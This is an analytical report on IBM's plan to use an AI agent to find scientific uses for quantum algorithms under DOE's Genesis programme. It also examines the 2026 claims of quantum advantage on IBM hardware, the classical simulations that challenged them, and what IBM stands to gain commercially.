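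Uses for quantum algorithms are hard to find partly because few people know both the algorithms and the fields that might use them. Specialists in quantum algorithms seldom know much about genomics or epidemiology, for example, and universities tend to give more credit for inventing an algorithm than for finding a use for one. Language models are trained on text from many fields, so they might recognise a suitable problem even when it is described in terms unfamiliar to quantum specialists. Babbush and colleagues report early success with an internal Google tool based on the Gemini model, but give no figures. They also judged that AI could not yet make the creative leaps that most new algorithms require. AI has become much better at mathematics since then, so a project starting today could reasonably ask an agent to adapt algorithms as well as match them to problems.

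IBM's post does not mention the Google paper, but its plan is very similar. Google's team is also preparing a compendium for human readers that explains in simple terms what problem each of several dozen algorithms solves and when it is faster. Scientists would use it to look for matches in their own fields. IBM's agent could cover far more papers, but a scientist who knows the field is less likely to be fooled by a superficial resemblance.

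A problem can also fit an algorithm without being worth solving. The main bottleneck in drug discovery is finding out whether a drug is safe and effective in people, so generating candidate molecules faster might change little. Google's team chose several of its best simulation problems with outside experts, including the drug company Boehringer Ingelheim, the chemical company BASF and Sandia National Laboratories. An agent that works only from published papers may not identify which calculations are holding a field back.

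### What the agent would do

IBM Research assigns the agent to read research, propose matches, check them against formal criteria and explain its reasoning. Humans define the criteria and validate the proposals.

An agent might, for example, look for uses for an algorithm that solves large sets of linear equations. Battery engineers solve such equations to find temperatures, hydrologists to find groundwater pressures and power engineers to find voltages. Their papers may never use the words "linear equations", so a keyword search could miss them. A language model could recognise the shared mathematics and extract the details needed to check the algorithm's criteria, such as the number of unknowns, the form of the data and the result the scientists want.

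Papers often leave out some of this information. The agent will produce many false matches if it assumes a missing figure meets the criterion, and will miss true matches if it assumes the figure fails. A good explanation would therefore quote the paper's evidence for each criterion, and mark the criterion as unknown if there is none, so that the expert can see what still needs checking.

According to ixbt.com's *IBM выделит $50 млн на доступ к квантовым компьютерам*, the team will also estimate the computing resources each match needs and test matches on IBM's quantum computers. IBM's post does not mention these steps. For most matches, today's machines could run only a small version of the problem that a laptop can also solve. Such a test could show that the circuit works, but not that the full-sized version would beat a classical computer.

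### What must the criteria test?

IBM's post does not list its criteria. Useful criteria would have to cover at least the size of the speedup, the input, the output, the machine required and the competing classical methods.

The size of the speedup matters because quantum computers perform each step much more slowly than classical computers. Suppose a supercomputer can do a trillion steps a second and a quantum computer only 100, each made up of thousands of gates. With a quadratic speedup, a problem that takes N classical steps takes √N quantum steps, so the quantum computer is faster only on problems that would take the supercomputer more than three years. With a quartic speedup, which reduces N steps to the fourth root of N, it is faster on any problem that would take the supercomputer more than about 21 seconds. Babbush and colleagues think a practical advantage in the next two decades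 will probably require a speedup greater than quadratic.

IBM says it will begin with "proven quantum algorithms", but a proof may cover only the hardest possible inputs, and the inputs scientists have may be easy for a classical computer. Babbush and colleagues list just 15 problems with a greater than quadratic speedup on typical cases and a practically unlimited supply of such cases. More than half come from number theory. Community detection, which means finding clusters in a network, is one of the few with an obvious link to other sciences. IBM's choice of starting algorithms could therefore determine whether the agent's search succeeds.

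Loading the data can cancel out a quantum algorithm's speedup. An algorithm may need only a few thousand steps to process a billion measurements, but a quantum computer that loads a million measurements a second would take about 17 minutes to load them all. It would have to reload them for every run, because reading out the result destroys the quantum state. The best candidates are therefore problems whose inputs a short formula can generate.

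The output is just as restricted, since each shot returns only one string of zeros and ones. Reading out a billion numbers would take at least tens of millions of shots even if every digit were useful, and usually far more. Suitable problems have answers that consist of one number or a few. Babbush and colleagues add that someone must be able to check the answer with a classical computer, a second quantum computer or an experiment.

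A candidate algorithm also has to run on a quantum computer that is feasible to build. Babbush and colleagues collected estimates for nine algorithms outside quantum simulation, each for a particular problem size. They range from 300 to 28,000 logical qubits, so none would fit on IBM's planned Starling, which is to have 200. But such estimates have fallen by orders of magnitude over the past decade, so the team should keep a candidate that fails only this test and check it again later.

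Classical competition is probably the hardest criterion to automate. The best classical methods keep improving, and many work well in practice although nobody has proved that they should. The agent would need to search for these methods as carefully as it searches for matches between problems and quantum algorithms. A real quantum advantage may also be temporary. If a problem has only a limited number of interesting cases, a classical AI model might learn from the ones a quantum computer has solved and predict the rest.

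### A plausible match that fails

In 2009, Aram Harrow, Avinatan Hassidim and Seth Lloyd published a quantum algorithm for linear equations, now called HHL after their initials. It solves

Ax = b,

where A is a table of known coefficients, b is a list of known numbers and x is the list of unknowns. For example, the equations 2x₁ + x₂ = 5 and x₁ + 3x₂ = 10 have the solution x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3.

HHL stores the unknowns as the weights of a quantum state, so 30 qubits are enough for a billion unknowns. Its running time grows roughly as

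log N × s<sup>2</sup> × κ<sup>2</sup> / ε.

Here N is the number of unknowns, s is the largest number of non-zero coefficients in any one equation, and ε is the error the user will accept. The condition number, κ, measures how much a small change in b can affect the solution. A classical computer needs at least N steps just to write down the answer, so HHL looks exponentially faster if s and κ stay small.

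Now suppose the agent finds a paper about the steady temperature inside a battery pack. The engineers divide the pack into a grid with 1,000 points along each edge, which gives a billion unknown temperatures. Each equation links one point to its six neighbours, so s is only 7. On a quick reading, a huge set of equations with so few coefficients in each seems to meet HHL's requirements.

| Test | The battery problem | Result |
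|---|---|---|
| Speedup | κ is about 400,000 and grows with the grid | Fail |
| Input | Cheap if a formula gives the heat sources, expensive if they are a billion measurements | Depends |
| Output | Possible for one average temperature, not for a full map | Depends |
| Machine size | About 400 million gates per run | Fail |
| Classical rival | An ordinary computer can solve it in minutes | Fail |

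For this kind of grid, with n points along each edge, κ is about 0.4n<sup>2</sup>, so doubling the resolution quadruples it. HHL's running time depends on the square of κ, which here is 160 billion. Later versions of the algorithm have running times that grow only in proportion to κ, but they would still need around 400,000 steps in a row. At 1,000 gates per step, one run would take 400 million gates, four times Starling's planned limit.

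At a million gates a second, each run would last almost seven minutes. Estimating one average temperature to within 1% could take about 10,000 runs, or 46 days. Reading out the full temperature map would take at least a billion runs, or more than 12,000 years.

Engineers already have a fast classical method called multigrid, which solves the equations on a coarse grid first and uses the result to correct the solution on finer grids. At roughly 100 operations per point, it needs about 100 billion operations, which a good laptop can do in minutes. Rewriting the equations to reduce κ would help the quantum computer, but classical solvers use the same technique, and the limits on input and output would remain.

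The team couldn't avoid this problem just by generating equations at random. Babbush and colleagues warn that for random tables with few non-zero coefficients, the quantity of interest is often close to a predictable average. A classical program could then give that average as its answer.

The HHL paper has more than 4,000 citations, yet Babbush and colleagues knew of no paper that had identified a promising real-world use with a greater than quadratic speedup. This suggests that such uses of HHL are very rare, which would make the agent's job much harder. It doesn't prove that none exist, because most of the citing papers were probably not looking for one.

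### How many of the matches would be false?

Suppose the agent reads a million papers, 100 of which contain a true match. If it finds 90% of the true matches and wrongly flags only 1% of the other papers, experts would receive 90 true matches and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one candidate in 100 would be worth pursuing.

In general, the share of candidates that are true is

rb / (rb + f(1 − b)),

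where b is the share of papers with a true match, r is the share of true matches that the agent finds and f is the share of unsuitable papers that it wrongly flags. The next table keeps r at 90% and f at 1%.

| True matches in a million papers | True matches found | False matches | Share of candidates that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 10 | 9 | 10,000 | 0.09% |
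| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 0% |

The experts would receive about 10,000 candidates whether the papers contained 100 true matches or none, so they could hardly judge from a long list whether the search was working.

If an expert spent half an hour on each candidate, the review would take about 5,000 hours, or two and a half years of full-time work. At $100 an hour, it would cost about $500,000, as much as the smallest Phase I award. For half of the candidates to be suitable, the agent could flag only about one in every 11,000 unsuitable papers.

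A second check that also kept 90% of the true matches and passed only 1% of the false ones would leave experts with 81 true and 100 false candidates, which they could review in about 90 hours. But this works only if the two checks make different mistakes. Suppose half of the false matches pass the second check too, because the papers leave out the condition number and both checks assume it is small. Experts would then receive about 5,050 false matches with the 81 true ones. A calculation that estimates the condition number would be a much more useful second check than asking the same model again.

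The team will also struggle to measure how many true matches the agent misses, since nobody has a complete list. The team could test the agent by hiding known matches among the papers, but there are few good ones and the model has probably read about them in training. It could disguise them by rewriting each problem in another field's vocabulary. The team could also include near misses, such as the battery problem, and count how many the agent rejects.

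### Testing the criteria themselves

Automatic checks can contain mistakes, even for questions with exact answers. *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (2026) describes a system that sets up challenges in which competing agents submit programs to improve quantum circuits. Each challenge needs a verifier, a program that checks and scores the submissions. The researchers tested the verifiers before opening the challenges and found several faults.

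One verifier checked only the phases of a circuit, which are just part of what the circuit does to its qubits, so it could have accepted incorrect circuits. The researchers discovered this when they tested it on a submission it was supposed to reject. In another challenge, they tried to reproduce published values and found two defects in their own description of the physical system. For a third, they worked out the best possible scores for small cases by trying every option. Any submission that appeared to beat those scores would have revealed a fault in the verifier.

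IBM's team could use similar tests, though its criteria are harder to turn into a program. Software can count the gates in a circuit exactly. But to check whether a better classical method exists, an agent has to search a large and changing literature, and if it finds none, it may have missed one.

In a Genesis project at Argonne National Laboratory, agents design circuits, so the project can rely more on automatic scoring. Anna McCoy leads it, according to Argonne's *Genesis Mission Research Projects*, and the partners are the quantum computing company Infleqtion, Northwestern University and Dakota State University. The team starts with nuclear physics calculations and looks for an efficient way to run them on a quantum computer.

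Finding a use for a quantum algorithm involves choosing how to represent the problem in qubits, how to prepare the starting state, which solver to use, how to measure the result and which hardware to run it on. With ten options for each of these, there would be 100,000 combinations. The U.S. Department of Energy describes a network in which each point is a design decision and each link records whether two decisions are compatible and how well they should perform together. Agents search this network for good combinations and judge the results by measures such as circuit depth, accuracy and the resources needed.

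A poor circuit does Argonne's team little harm, because software can usually reject it without an expert. But even an excellent circuit would not show that a quantum computer is the best tool for the nuclear problem. IBM's project is meant to determine whether a quantum computer is the best tool for problems that nobody has chosen in advance.

Other Genesis teams use AI to improve quantum computing itself. A team led by Virginia Tech has $720,000 to design better error-correcting codes, according to RQS (2026), a quantum simulation institute with a researcher on the team. Isaac Kim of UC Davis leads a search for a better version of a small component that many quantum algorithms use. Success could make more of IBM's candidates practical to run, because they would need smaller machines.

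### Where the project fits in DOE's programme

IBM's announcement leaves out the project's title, leader, partners and focus area. The closest topic in DOE's March 2026 call for applications is "Discovering Quantum Algorithms with AI". DOE mainly wants AI to discover new algorithms, whereas IBM is starting from existing ones. However, the topic also includes turning algorithms into applications.

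The topic has five focus areas: error correction for specific applications, software tools for fault-tolerant computers, chemistry and materials, fusion plasmas, and nuclear and particle physics. Software tools seem the best fit, because DOE wants them to deliver a quantum advantage in science. But DOE asks for new building blocks for algorithms rather than a search for uses, so IBM may have applied under another topic.

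DOE requires a Phase I team to include at least two of three kinds of institution: national laboratories or scientific user facilities, companies, and universities or other nonprofits. IBM must therefore have at least one partner that is not a company. That partner does not need DOE funding, but it must contribute ideas to the research. The partner is probably not Argonne or Brookhaven, since neither Argonne's project list nor Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026) includes a project led by IBM.

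There appears to be no public confirmation that IBM and DOE have signed an agreement. DOE's selection in July only opened negotiations, and soon afterwards MIT said funding for its own Genesis projects was still pending.

### The terms of a Phase I award

A Phase I project lasts nine months. After six months, DOE decides whether the team may compete for a much larger Phase II award, though teams can ask to delay this review by up to three months. Only a small fraction will win Phase II funding, and the other projects will end, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Genesis Mission* (2026). A Phase II award would last three years and total about $6 million to $15 million. The team would have to include a company and either a national laboratory or a user facility.

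The schedule has already slipped. DOE told applicants to plan for a start on 1 July 2026, but it didn't announce the selections until 22 July. Its original call gave Phase I teams until 17 December to apply for Phase II, but a team that started on 22 July would not reach the six-month point until 22 January 2027. DOE will therefore have to take applications before it reviews the teams' work, or accept them after the original deadline.

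Companies must help pay for the research, but DOE has described the rule in two ways. In the March call, each company must cover at least 20% of its own part of the budget. In April, DOE said that the 20% applies to the cost of the whole project and that the lead institution decides how to divide it among the team. If a project costs $750,000 and IBM's part is $150,000, IBM would have to contribute at least $30,000 under the March wording. Under the April wording, the team as a whole would have to contribute $150,000.

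DOE also expected companies to receive no more than about 20% of the money a team requested. For an award of $500,000 to $750,000, that would be $100,000 to $150,000, so most of the award might go to IBM's partners even though IBM leads the project. DOE may have been more flexible with teams led by companies.

DOE counts staff costs and the value of services as contributions, so IBM may be able to contribute its share as quantum computing time. At IBM's Premium price, $150,000 would cover about 52 hours. IBM has not said whether it would also count those hours towards its $50 million pledge.

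By the review, each team must provide a quantitative assessment of whether its use of AI could lead to a "transformative scientific capability". IBM could give two groups of experts the same algorithms and number of hours, but give only one group the agent, and count how many matches from each group pass every criterion. If true matches are as rare as the experience with HHL suggests, both groups might find none in six months. IBM would then have to rely on easier measures, such as how many disguised matches the agent recognises and how many near misses it rejects.

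## Do quantum computers yet beat ordinary ones at useful science?

Quantum computers probably beat ordinary ones at some artificial tasks. In science, researchers using IBM's machines have at least one credible claim to an advantage. It concerns a model of a magnet, and no published classical calculation appears to have matched the result. None of this work has yet produced a discovery that matters outside quantum physics.

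### What a claim has to show

A claim of quantum advantage must state the task precisely, including the accuracy required. A classical method might get within 5% of an answer in a second but take a year to get within 0.1%, so the required accuracy can determine which computer is faster. The claim also needs good reasons to trust the quantum answer and a comparison with the best classical method. The comparison is the hardest part, because someone may later invent a better classical method.

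IBM has changed its definition of quantum advantage. In an earlier explanation, IBM counted any computation that a quantum computer could run more accurately, cheaply or efficiently than a classical one. By July 2026, IBM's *Researchers demonstrate quantum advantage through trusted quantum computation* required a computation beyond what classical computing can achieve alone and a result that could be rigorously validated. A calculation that is merely cheaper on a quantum computer would meet only the first definition.

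Some answers are much easier to check than others. In Quantum Zeitgeist's *IBM’s quantum breakthrough arrives at CES 2026*, IBM's Borja Peropadre describes three kinds of problem. The first is factoring a large number, and anyone can check the answer by multiplying the factors. The second is finding the lowest energy of a molecule, where the lower of two results is better, as with SQD. The third is calculating an average, such as the magnetisation of a material, and it has no such test. IBM's strongest scientific claims are of this third kind.

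The purpose of the task also matters. Nobody needs the output of a random circuit, so beating a supercomputer at producing it is an advantage on an artificial task. Calculating how a magnet behaves answers a physicist's question. That answer is an important discovery if it is new and correct and changes what other people do, such as which salt an engineer chooses for a fusion plant.

### IBM's 2023 experiment

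In June 2023, IBM researchers published a simulation of a magnet, run on a 127-qubit processor called Eagle. Each time step rotated every qubit and then made 144 pairs of neighbours interact, so 20 steps took 2,880 two-qubit interactions. A full list of the weights for 127 qubits would have about 10<sup>38</sup> entries, too many for a brute-force classical calculation. IBM called the result evidence of "utility", meaning accurate answers at a size beyond brute force, but did not claim to have beaten every classical method.

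Within weeks, Tomislav Begušić and Garnet Chan reproduced the results on a laptop, faster than the quantum computer had produced them, according to Quantum Pirates' *IBM Quantum advantage, Claude cracks HAWK PQC, AT&T and D-Wave, ZuriQ, Multiverse*. They avoided the huge list of weights by working backwards through the circuit from the quantity IBM had measured. At the end of the circuit, that quantity might involve only one qubit. Each step backwards adds more terms involving more qubits, but many terms are tiny and the program can drop them. For these circuits, few enough terms remained for a laptop to handle.

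Joseph Tindall and colleagues used a tensor network, which replaces the full list of weights with a web of small tables, one for each qubit. Entangled qubits can't be described separately, and the more strongly they are entangled, the larger their tables are. Calculations are easiest when the web has no closed loops. The loops in IBM's honeycomb layout are long, so Tindall's team could largely ignore them without losing much accuracy.

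The 2023 circuits have since become a standard test for new classical methods, and *CT-bMPS* (2026) used them as recently as October. Researchers have responded to other companies' claims in similar ways. *QSim-Arena* (2026) lists a simulation that used up to 567 qubits on a quantum annealer, a more specialised kind of machine. Kshetrimayum, Jahromi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum Advantage*, review cases from IBM, D-Wave and Google in which researchers simulated, or tried to simulate, an experiment with tensor networks. IBM has also disputed another company's claim. In 2019, Google estimated that a supercomputer would need 10,000 years for a task its quantum chip had finished in minutes, and IBM proposed a classical method that would take about two and a half days.

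### The claims of 2026

In November 2025, IBM and partners including the quantum software company Algorithmiq launched the Quantum Advantage Tracker, a public site where researchers post candidate results and others try to match them on ordinary computers. In Algorithmiq's announcement, Jay Gambetta, the director of IBM Research, predicted that "rigorous scientific verification" would confirm quantum advantage by the end of 2026. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, later told investors that partners would demonstrate the first examples that year, according to PostQuantum's *IBM's Quantum Advantage Claim* (2026).

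On 30 July 2026, eight days after the Genesis pledge, IBM and its partners announced three results. Greene (2026) reported in *IBM scientists claim they've achieved 'quantum advantage'* that they also dared others to prove them wrong. The researchers ran all three experiments mainly on ibm_boston, the Heron machine whose error rates appear in the earlier table, so DOE's laboratories could attempt similar work with the pledged time. The next table lists the strongest claims based on IBM hardware that still seem to stand in December, including a later one on Nighthawk.

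| Task | Qubits | Two-qubit gates | Classical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from a hard circuit (Heron, revised version) | 64, plus 12 for error checks | 2,644 | Infeasible with the methods considered |
| Sampling from a random circuit (Nighthawk r2) | 61 | 918 | Estimated 110 years on Frontier |
| A driven magnet (Heron) | Up to 74 | About 2,500 (estimate) | Best method reliable for about 12 of 30 cycles |
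| An echo in an uneven magnet (Heron) | 56 | 1,488 | Methods disagree with one another |

### Sampling from a hard circuit

In the first experiment, IBM and the University of Chicago sampled from a circuit built to be hard to simulate. Martiel, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, started with Clifford gates, a restricted set that an ordinary computer can simulate efficiently even on many qubits. They then added T gates, which that efficient method can't handle. One leading classical approach probably needs at least 2<sup>0.228t</sup> terms to approximate a circuit with t T gates. For the 314 T gates in the current version, that is about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> terms.

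The Clifford circuit also let the researchers judge the quality of the output. They used extra qubits to look for errors and discarded every run where they found one, which left about one run in 2,600. For the Clifford version, they measured a fidelity of 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how close the machine's state is to the intended one. Adding T gates creates no new noise on IBM's hardware, because the control system only adjusts the timing reference of later pulses. The researchers calculated how much harm the existing errors could do once the T gates were added, and concluded with 95% confidence that the hard circuit's fidelity was at least 0.349. This guarantee depends on assumptions about the noise, though weaker ones than earlier sampling experiments needed.

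IBM announced a different version in July, with 70 qubits in an open line and 468 T gates. The machine took 16.1 minutes to produce 2,051 usable samples. In August, *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (Manabe, Gu and Pan, 2026) reported a simulation of this version on 256 NVIDIA GPUs, which calculated the probabilities of all the published samples in 37.3 minutes.

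Manabe and colleagues did it by changing the direction of the calculation. Following 70 qubits forward in time can require storing 2<sup>70</sup> numbers. They instead moved along the line from one qubit to the next, keeping track of each qubit's whole history. The circuit had 70 layers of two-qubit gates, and each qubit shared a gate with a given neighbour in every second layer, so they had to store only 2<sup>35</sup> numbers, or 256 gigabytes. IBM had added T gates to make the simulation hard, but the gates had no effect on the memory or computation this method needed, because each acts on a single qubit and only changes the numbers in one of the small tables.

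A rival only has to match the quality of the quantum computer's imperfect samples. IBM reported a fidelity of at least 0.284 for that version, so a rival could match that bound by calculating about 583 of the 2,051 samples properly and choosing the rest at random. Manabe and colleagues estimate that this would take 10.6 minutes, less than IBM's machine needed. Their calculation also gave good evidence that the quantum computer had worked as IBM said. They estimated its fidelity at 0.35, which is consistent with IBM's lower bound.

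IBM and Chicago then joined the two ends of the line into a ring, and Manabe, Gu and Pan became co-authors of the revised paper. A simulation that moves around a ring has to track two boundaries instead of one. With 73 layers, that would take roughly 2<sup>73</sup> numbers, more than the 2<sup>64</sup> needed to follow all 64 qubits directly. The new experiment produced 1,389 usable samples in 14.5 minutes. Manabe and colleagues judge it infeasible to simulate with the exact tensor-network methods they considered, although another approach could still succeed.

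In the later Nighthawk experiment, a team including the company BlueQubit and the Swiss university EPFL took a million samples in 19 seconds, according to Techno-Science's *A calculation that would take a century completed in just 19 seconds*. That is about $15 of machine time at IBM's Premium price. The researchers used IBM's ordinary cloud service without special calibration, according to HuffPost Greece's *IBM*, so other customers could try the same thing. The figure of 110 years on Frontier is an estimate for one classical method, and such estimates can fall quickly, as Google's estimate of 10,000 years did.

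### Does a driven magnet keep oscillating?

The strongest scientific claim comes from the company Qedma, working with IBM, BlueQubit and RIKEN. In *Resolving Structure in Prethermal Floquet Dynamics with Precision Quantum Computation*, Leviatan, Watad and colleagues (2026) studied a model magnet driven by a repeating pattern of pulses. Such driving normally heats a system until any structure disappears. But in exact classical simulations of up to 35 qubits, the magnetisation kept oscillating, about once every four drive cycles. The oscillations were weaker in larger magnets, so it was unclear whether they would survive in a very large one.

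To find out, the researchers fitted the size of the oscillations, A, to the formula

A = ae<sup>−√N/ξ</sup> + c,

where N is the number of qubits and a, ξ and c are unknown. The first term shrinks to zero as the magnet grows, so the oscillations survive only if c is greater than zero. The exact simulations gave just three sizes (21, 28 and 35 qubits) for three unknowns. They put c at 0.0073, with a 68% range from −0.0037 to 0.012, which includes zero. After the researchers added quantum results for 51 and 74 qubits, c was 0.0096, with a range from 0.0081 to 0.011. If the formula is right, the oscillations very probably survive.

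Leviatan and colleagues tried several classical methods on the 51-qubit magnet. The best tensor-network calculation was reliable for about 12 cycles, then drifted upwards, which made no physical sense. The backwards method that had worked on a laptop in 2023 did worse. Two versions of it, run with about a trillion terms on 12,888 nodes of the Fugaku supercomputer, began to disagree after seven cycles. The researchers estimate that an accurate answer would take around 10<sup>30</sup> terms.

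The quantum results are also weakest in the late cycles, which matter most because the researchers used them to measure the size of the oscillations. They could use probabilistic error cancellation up to cycle 16, but from there to cycle 30 they relied on extrapolation, which can be biased. Their best evidence against a serious bias is that Quantinuum's trapped-ion computers, which have quite different noise, gave matching results at the cycles tested. The conclusion also applies only to strips of the honeycomb at most two cells wide. Even so, this claim comes closest to a discovery, because the quantum computer helped settle a question that the exact simulations had left open.

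### An echo with no agreed answer

Researchers from Algorithmiq, IBM and several universities studied how information spreads through a magnet in which some regions respond faster than others (Barron, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026, *Observable Estimation in the Absence of Classical Verification*). They ran a circuit, slightly disturbed some of the qubits and then ran the exact reverse of the circuit. The share of the original signal that comes back is called the echo.

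An echo can be corrected for noise by running it again without the disturbance. The true answer is then exactly 1, so any lower reading shows how much signal the noise has removed. If the machine gives 0.20 without the disturbance and 0.12 with it (invented figures), the corrected echo is 0.12 / 0.20 = 0.60. Each reading took about 45 minutes, so a pair would cost about $4,300 at IBM's Premium price.

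The correction works only if noise weakens both readings by the same factor. To test this, Barron and colleagues repeated the measurement on a second processor, with slower gates and with two kinds of added noise. The uncorrected readings differed by up to a factor of two, but the corrected ones agreed to within 0.03. That agreement is good evidence that the correction is stable, though the corrected readings could still all be wrong by the same amount.

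One of the two main classical methods matched the quantum computer's results at one end of the range tested, and the other matched them at the opposite end. In between, all three gave different results. Barron and colleagues conclude only that the quantum answer is the most credible of those they considered. Their team includes Tindall, who led one of the classical replies to IBM in 2023, so they are less likely to have overlooked an obvious rival method.

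### A 3,000-fold speedup that disappeared

Another speedup claimed on IBM hardware has since shrunk. The software company Q-CTRL used 120 qubits to simulate electrons moving along a chain of 60 sites, and calculated 7,260 quantities from 166 seconds of machine time. It first reported a speedup of about 3,000 times over classical methods, later revised to 500. Another group's GPU program then reduced the advantage to 36 times.

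On 17 August, Ouyang, Chi and Chan (2026) showed in *Fast classical simulation of 'Fast, accurate, high-resolution simulation of large-scale Fermi-Hubbard models'* that up to 120 GPUs could calculate all 7,260 quantities in less than 166 seconds, for about $30 of cloud computing. The classical method was faster, more accurate and cheaper than the quantum run, which would cost about $133 at IBM's Premium price. Chan had also helped to match IBM's 2023 experiment with a classical simulation.

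Ouyang and colleagues, like Manabe and colleagues, calculated along the line of qubits instead of forward in time. Claims based on a single open line of qubits now look especially vulnerable to this method. The driven magnet and the echo use a two-dimensional layout, where each step sideways has to track the histories of several qubits at once. This requires more computation, but a narrow strip is still easier to simulate than a wide sheet.

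### AI as a rival

AI could compete with quantum computers by doing the same simulations on ordinary chips. A neural network can learn to calculate the weight of each configuration in a quantum state, such as a string of 56 zeros and ones. The full list for 56 qubits has about 7 × 10<sup>16</sup> weights, while a network might have ten million adjustable numbers. The network can stand in for the list if the weights follow patterns it can learn. When the task is to find the lowest energy of a molecule, results from a network and a quantum computer can be compared directly, because the lower one is better. The driven magnet is harder for a network, because entanglement grows with time and small errors can build up from step to step.

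AI agents can also look for better classical algorithms. *QSim-Arena*, published in November, describes a system for developing simulation methods and comparing them with the latest competing methods. It does not claim state-of-the-art results in either classical or quantum computing. It also warns that an agent's claimed record is only as strong as the methods it was compared with, and that an overlooked published technique could overturn it. If such agents become good at finding techniques like the sideways method, claims of quantum advantage may be overturned sooner than when the search depended on a few specialists.

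There are theoretical limits to what AI can do here. Martiel and colleagues prove that, if two conjectures hold, no efficient classical program can sample from typical circuits in their family. In this field, the conjectures are usually that approximating the output probabilities is about as hard for typical circuits as for the worst ones, and that a widely believed ranking of problems by difficulty does not collapse. The theorem is not specifically about language models, but a language model is also a classical program that samples its output, one token at a time. The limit should therefore apply to any model whose computing needs grow moderately with circuit size.

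Training a model on the quantum computer's output would not help much either. The revised circuit has 2<sup>64</sup>, or about 18 billion billion, possible outputs, but IBM's experiment produced only 1,389 samples. The same output would almost never appear twice, so a model would have very little to learn from.

The theorem describes what happens as circuits grow, so it cannot rule out a fast simulation of one particular 64-qubit circuit. It also covers only an artificial task. There is no comparable proof for the driven magnet, and Leviatan and colleagues say that fundamental results essentially rule out such a proof for methods based on error mitigation. A neural network might therefore match the magnet calculation, which is more useful, even if it fails at the artificial task.

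### Has IBM's prediction come true?

Gambetta thinks so. "We are now firmly in the quantum advantage era," he said in IBM's announcement (2026). Vellante (2026) calls the 2026 goal "generally accepted as met" in *IBM Quantum and the race to make scientific advantage useful to industry*. This probably overstates the agreement. The consultant Marin Ivezic argues in PostQuantum's *IBM Declares a “Quantum Advantage Era.” The Three Papers Make Different Claims* (2026) that IBM presented three results of unequal strength as if they proved the same thing. He accepts the advances in checking quantum results, but points out that IBM's own tracker still listed the three as "active candidates" for further testing.

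Two academic specialists quoted there are also cautious. Dominik Hangleiter of ETH Zurich says the claim in the magnet and echo papers is essentially that their results seem hard to simulate, and he considers that claim appropriate. Jens Eisert of the Free University of Berlin thinks scientists gain confidence in quantum advantage gradually, with no single moment of proof. IBM partly agrees with them. When it announced the results, it said it expected the exchange with classical researchers to continue. Martiel and colleagues, who include Gambetta, expect better methods to reduce the time it takes to simulate their circuit.

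The mathematician Gil Kalai has long made a more fundamental objection, that noise will always prevent quantum computers from gaining a large advantage. *The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (2026) defends this position against the reply that sceptics must also explain how classical computers could simulate real quantum systems. The paper accepts that the reply is fair and suggests that AI may help to find such simulations.

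The sampling experiment gives optimists a partial answer to Kalai. By discarding runs with detected errors, the researchers reduced the effective error rate of a two-qubit gate about tenfold, and the classical simulation of the first version supported their fidelity estimate. But they acknowledge that the method can't be extended to much larger circuits, because they kept so few runs. IBM plans for Starling to correct errors without discarding runs, which would be a stronger answer.

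Whether the prediction has come true depends on the version. IBM also predicted that the quantum community would have "uncovered the first quantum advantages" by the end of 2026, and on present evidence it probably has, at least for sampling. Krishna's version, that partners would demonstrate the first examples, is plausible because of Qedma's work on a magnet. Gambetta promised confirmation by rigorous verification, which has not clearly happened. At the end of November, Exame's *Como a IBM checou o resultado de um cálculo quântico* (2026) reported that later studies had extended what classical computers could simulate and that the comparison was still open.

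None of the three versions requires the result to be useful. Gambetta next aims to show an impact on industry by 2028, which he says will depend on working with companies' researchers and with specialists in classical computing.

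## What does IBM stand to gain, and is the arrangement fair?

IBM stands to gain trained users, evidence that its machines are useful in science, and a better position when DOE starts paying for much larger quantum computers. These gains could easily be worth more to IBM than the free computer time costs it. That doesn't make the arrangement unfair, because the laboratories benefit too and DOE still works with many of IBM's rivals. The arrangement's main weakness is that DOE has published little that would let outsiders check how it deals with IBM.

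### What IBM gets for free machine time

In June 2026, seven weeks before the pledge, IBM announced plans to spend more than $10 billion on quantum computing over five years. The money is for research, equipment, manufacturing, partnerships and buying other companies. The pledge is worth at most 0.5% of that sum, and the free computer time probably costs IBM much less than its list price.

This plan costs an average of $2 billion a year, while IBM's quantum programme has signed contracts worth more than $1.1 billion since 2017, or around $120 million a year. IBM is therefore betting on a much larger future market. That market will need people who can use quantum computers and problems worth running on them, and DOE's laboratories have many skilled scientists and hard problems.

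Suppose the free time costs IBM $10 million in staff and lost sales, and IBM earns 30 cents of profit on each dollar of later sales. IBM would recover that cost if the gift led to about $33 million in extra contracts, which is 3% of what it has signed since 2017. Both assumptions are invented, but they illustrate how little extra business IBM would need.

IBM also learns from the scientists' work. The molten salt study, for example, showed IBM which part of its chemistry workflow to improve next. And if a national laboratory made a discovery on an IBM machine, other customers would probably find that more convincing than anything IBM could publish about itself.

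### Anderon, the chip foundry

IBM has a much larger sum at stake with the Department of Commerce, which has signed a letter of intent to provide $1 billion for Anderon, a new IBM company that would make quantum chips in Albany, New York. IBM would add $1 billion in cash, along with intellectual property, equipment and staff.

The letter does not guarantee the money. According to IBM's announcement, included in The Quantum Insider's *IBM and U.S. Department of Commerce Announce Proposed $1 Billion CHIPS Award*, Anderon's launch depended on final agreements that the two sides still had to negotiate.

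Anderon would be a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. It would start with wafers for superconducting qubits, the type IBM uses, and later add other types. IBM could then earn money from some rivals' machines as well as its own, and so benefit from growth across the field. But those rivals would depend on a company that IBM founded, and might worry about sharing their designs with it.

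The Commerce Department proposed nine awards on the same day, worth $2.013 billion in total, and IBM's was almost half of that. According to RTTNews' *Quantum Computing Stocks Rally After U.S. Announces $2 Billion Funding Plan* (2026), the chipmaker GlobalFoundries was to get $375 million for a foundry of its own, and six quantum computing companies were to get up to $100 million each. IBM's stock rose 12.43% that day, while shares in the much smaller D-Wave rose by a third.

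No public evidence suggests that IBM offered the laboratories free computer time in return for the Anderon money. The pledge and the money involve different departments, and the Commerce Department announced its plan first. Still, IBM hopes to receive $1 billion from the government, so it has an obvious reason to support one of the president's favourite programmes.

### Quantum Genesis

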